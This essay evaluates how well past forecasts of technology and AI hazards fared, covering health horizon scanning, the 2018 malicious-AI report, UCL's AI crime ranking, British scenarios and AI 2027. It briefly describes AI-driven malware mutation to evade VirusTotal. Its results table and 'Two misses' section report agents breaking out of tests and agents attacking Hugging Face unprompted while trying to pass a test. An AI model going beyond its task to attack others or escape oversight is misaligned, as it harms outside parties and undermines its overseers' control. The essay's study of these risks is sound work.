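In *Assessing the accuracy of forecasting* (2004), Simpson, Hyde and colleagues evaluated Britain's National Horizon Scanning Centre, which warned the health service about new technologies. They treated its predictions like the results of a medical test and compared them with experts' opinions of each technology's impact three to five years later.

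| Measure | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Important technologies that the centre flagged | 71% | 36–92% |
| Unimportant technologies that it left unflagged | 73% | 64–80% |
| Flagged technologies that proved important (precision) | 14% | 6–30% |
| Unflagged technologies that proved unimportant | 98% | 92–99% |

These percentages fit a sample with about 7 important technologies, of which the centre flagged 5, and about 30 false alarms. The 98% is less impressive than it looks because, on those numbers, about 94% of all the technologies were unimportant, so a centre that never flagged anything would have been right that often.

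A precision of 14% may be acceptable when a false alarm leads only to some extra reading. But if important technologies had made up 1% of the total instead of about 6%, the same centre's precision would have been under 3%.

Simpson and colleagues warn that the centre may have reduced the impact of some technologies by helping the health service control their adoption, which would make correct predictions look like false alarms. They also admit that expert opinion is an imperfect standard.

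Other health researchers have judged scanning by different standards. Packer, Fung and Stevens (2012), in *Analyzing 10 years of early awareness and alert activity*, checked the same centre against databases kept by its users and foreign partners. This can reveal a drug that the centre overlooked, but only if somebody else noticed it. Puñal-Riobóo, López-Loureiro and colleagues (2025), in *PD155 RedETS Horizon Scanning*, studied a Spanish programme that identified 338 technologies between 2016 and 2023. In a preliminary analysis of the programme's main sources, 31% of the technologies later had full assessments, all of them three years after the programme identified them. That is useful lead time, although an assessment shows only that officials took a technology seriously.

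### The 2018 report on malicious uses of AI

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) considered technologies that already existed or were plausible within five years. The report grew out of a workshop in Oxford and lists 19 kinds of attack without ranking them. Its 26 authors knew of no publicly documented AI-based attack at the time.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* warned in February 2018 that software could soon imitate people's voices so well that nobody could tell the recordings from real ones. The voice-cloning fraud followed in March 2019. Companies were already selling such software in 2018, so the warning took no great foresight. It identified a specific hazard in advance but didn't prevent the fraud.

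A more impressive passage in the 2018 report describes how attackers could submit versions of the same malicious program to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with more than 60 security tools, and use AI to find the versions that got through. The Russian group in Anthropic's 2026 threat report used nearly the same method, but this evidence became public about three years after the 2018 report's five-year period ended.

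In one of the report's fictional scenarios, a cleaning robot joins a ministry's own robots, recognises the finance minister and explodes. No such assassination is publicly known, so the scenario was a false alarm within that period. Brundage and colleagues said their scenarios were not definitive forecasts and that some might never happen. That is a fair defence of the false alarms, but accepting it should also mean giving the report less credit for its hits.

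### University College London's ranking of AI crimes

A team at University College London led by Lewis Griffin ranked the hazards it identified. According to ZDNet's *Evil AI*, the researchers compiled 20 AI-enabled crimes from academic papers, news and popular culture. A few dozen experts then spent two days discussing how serious each could become over the next 15 years.

The experts worked in five groups and judged each crime by its harm (*h*), the criminal's profit (*p*), how achievable it was (*a*) and how hard it would be to defeat (*d*). The caption to the ranking in *AI-enabled future crime* (2020) gives the rule for combining the standardised results:

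concern = the smaller of (*a* + *d*) and (*h* + *p*)

A crime therefore rates highly only if it is both practical and damaging. An attack that scores 2.5 for harm and profit together but −1.2 for the other pair gets a result of −1.2, lower than a petty crime that scores 0 for both. If better AI later raises the attack's achievability by 2 points, its result rises to 0.8. The rule is sensible for a ranking that experts repeat every year, but a single workshop can't use it to set priorities for 15 years.

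The Police Foundation's *AI enabled future crime* (2020) reports that experts ranked audio and video impersonation first among AI-enabled crimes. The ranking came too late to warn of the 2019 voice fraud, but it did give early warning of fraud by video. The experts discussed criminals impersonating a relative on a video call, and in early 2024 the engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million after an employee in Hong Kong joined a video call with faked colleagues.

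The Next Web's *Deepfakes are the most worrying AI crime researchers warn* lists the five other crimes of greatest concern: driverless vehicles used as weapons, tailored phishing, blackmail with data harvested online, attacks on AI-controlled systems, and fake news. Automated hacking was not on the list, although it has since become a much clearer danger than weaponised cars. The experts rated burglar robots as a minor concern because they would be easy to catch, and that rating looks right so far.

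### The British scenarios of 2023

The scenarios for 2030 that British officials built from five critical uncertainties are harder to grade, because they have no probabilities and the year has not arrived. The Government Office for Science reviewed the uncertainties for its June 2026 update and decided that they still captured the main questions about AI's future. This is modest evidence that the officials chose the right uncertainties, though the Office was judging its own work.

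Some of the pairs of opposite outcomes fitted events badly. For access, the two outcomes were that a few big companies would control the best models or that many developers would have them. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a system trained at a fraction of its Western competitors' costs, and China has since led in open-weight models. By 2026, a few companies had the best models, but anyone could download others that were only months behind.

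The Office's later corrections to two of the scenarios suggest that the 2023 team also tended to expect slow progress. ChatGPT alone grew from roughly 200 million weekly users in mid-2024 to around 800 million in late 2025. Officials could use the scenarios from the start, but everyone else lost about 17 months of possible warning because publication was delayed.

### The results together

The table uses publicly known cases up to late 2026. Harm that nobody reported could turn some of the false alarms into hits.

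| Hazard | Who named it, and when | Rank | Outcome | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitated voices | 2018 report | None | Fraud in March 2019 | Hit, 13 months ahead |
| Malware that AI rebuilds to avoid detection | 2018 report | None | Reported in 2026 | Hit, but later than expected |
| Robot assassin | 2018 report | None | No known case | False alarm within five years |
| Impersonation by video | London ranking, 2020 | Part of the top-ranked crime | Arup fraud in 2024 | Hit, over three years ahead |
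| Driverless vehicles as weapons | London ranking, 2020 | Top six of 20 | No known attack | False alarm so far, with a horizon of 2035 |
| AI that acts without human input and sets its own goals | British scenarios, 2023 | No probability | Agents broke out of tests in 2026 | Partial hit, too general |
| Emotional reliance on chatbots | None of the three clearly named it | None | Lawsuit over a death in 2024 | Miss |
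| Test agents that attack outside companies | None of the three clearly named it | None | Hugging Face attack in July 2026 | Miss |

These rows were chosen to show different kinds of result, so they cannot be used to calculate an overall precision. A proper score would need to cover all 19 attacks from 2018 and all 20 crimes from 2020, with the rules for what counts as a hit written in advance.

### Two misses

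In October 2024, a mother in Florida sued Character.AI, which offers chatbot companions, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one. There had been signs for decades that people could form such attachments. In the 1960s, users of ELIZA, one of the first chatbots, confided in it although it mostly rephrased what they typed.

Brundage and colleagues came close to identifying this hazard when they wrote that convincing chatbots might win people's trust through longer conversations, but they were thinking of fraudsters. Because their report covered only deliberate attacks and the London team studied crimes, neither group had much reason to consider a lonely customer using a product as its maker intended. The British scenarios covered how large a part AI would play in daily life, which could include companionship, though they did not mention it.

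The limits on scope also help explain why the 2018 report missed the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's agents attacked the company while trying to pass a test, though nobody had told them to. Apollo Research's 2025 warning about internal deployment came closer because it identified where the danger would arise, but it did not focus on attacks on outside companies.

The Government Office for Science's update named both "human dependence on AI" and systems "operating outside human control" as possible sources of significant harm. These were reasonable entries in a list of risks but poor early warnings of the Florida lawsuit or the Hugging Face attack. The update came out on 15 June 2026, long after the lawsuit and less than four weeks before the attack. "Dependence" was also a broad term that could describe an office that can't work without its software.

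### Forecasts with numbers

A forecast with a probability is easier to grade than a named hazard. One common measure is the Brier score:

score = (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the forecast probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 10% to a milestone that AI then reaches scores 0.81, while one who gives 60% scores 0.16. A single bad score proves little, because events with a 10% chance sometimes happen. But if experts give 10% to each of 20 unrelated milestones and AI reaches 10 of them, they have almost certainly underestimated progress.

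The Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, asks AI experts and people with strong forecasting records for such probabilities. It says that its median expert appears to underestimate AI progress. The median can hide a minority who were right. Still, a ministry that uses expert forecasts should at least test its plans against faster progress than the median expert expects. The World Economic Forum's rankings can't be graded in the same way because they don't include probabilities.

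*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, erred in the other direction. Its authors later estimated that reality had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace in 2025, and then revised this to nearer 75%. If the pace stays constant:

actual time = predicted time / relative pace

If progress runs at 65% of the predicted pace, a development predicted for 24 months after publication would arrive after about 37 months. At 75%, it would arrive after 32. A delay of 8 to 13 months is a small error for a scenario that many readers considered far-fetched. But the grade is a self-assessment, and a single average can hide large differences between the things it measures. It also covers only the speed of progress, not the scenario's most alarming claims about AI escaping human control.

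### Different errors need different repairs

More frequent forecasts can correct an error about timing, but they can't reveal a hazard that nobody has thought to ask about. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts could have had perfect Brier scores on every benchmark question and still given no warning about chatbot companions. To catch such hazards, a programme needs a wider scoping question and some scanners who study ordinary users as well as attackers.

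Health scanning shows that timing errors occur even under good conditions. *Closing the loop between horizon scanning and health technology assessment* (Khan, Gonzalez-Moral and colleagues, 2023) followed 693 medicine topics that English scanners had submitted for assessment. The assessment body prioritised 94% of them, so the scanners were nearly always right about relevance. But it sent 27 topics back, most often because they had arrived too early. It also suspended or terminated about 20%, mainly because companies withdrew their applications or chose not to provide evidence, which the scanning system did not routinely record.

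These scanners had clinical trial registries, meetings with companies and a shared database in which companies list their upcoming medicines. AI scanners have no comparable database, so they should expect larger timing errors.

Forecasts about AI have been wrong about timing in both directions. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred. Brundage and colleagues report that 62% of visitors to a hacking conference expected AI-assisted attacks within 12 months, which was perhaps also too early. AISI's first estimate of the cyber trend was too slow. Adding or subtracting a year from every forecast would therefore correct some and make others worse. It is safer to give each warning a review date and check then whether the danger is closer.

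Better scanning would not have fixed two of the failures, because the warnings existed and were not acted on. OpenAI failed to respond to early signs of the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, and most of the conservation organisations hadn't heard of microplastics a year after the scan identified them.

A simple calculation shows why this matters for budgets:

chance of a response = chance of naming the hazard × chance that the warning reaches the right person × chance that this person acts

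Suppose the three chances are 70%, 40% and 30%, which multiply to about 8%. Raising the first to 90% with a better scan increases the result only to about 11%, while doubling the last increases it to about 17%. A programme can estimate its own figures if it records who received each warning, when they received it and what they did next.
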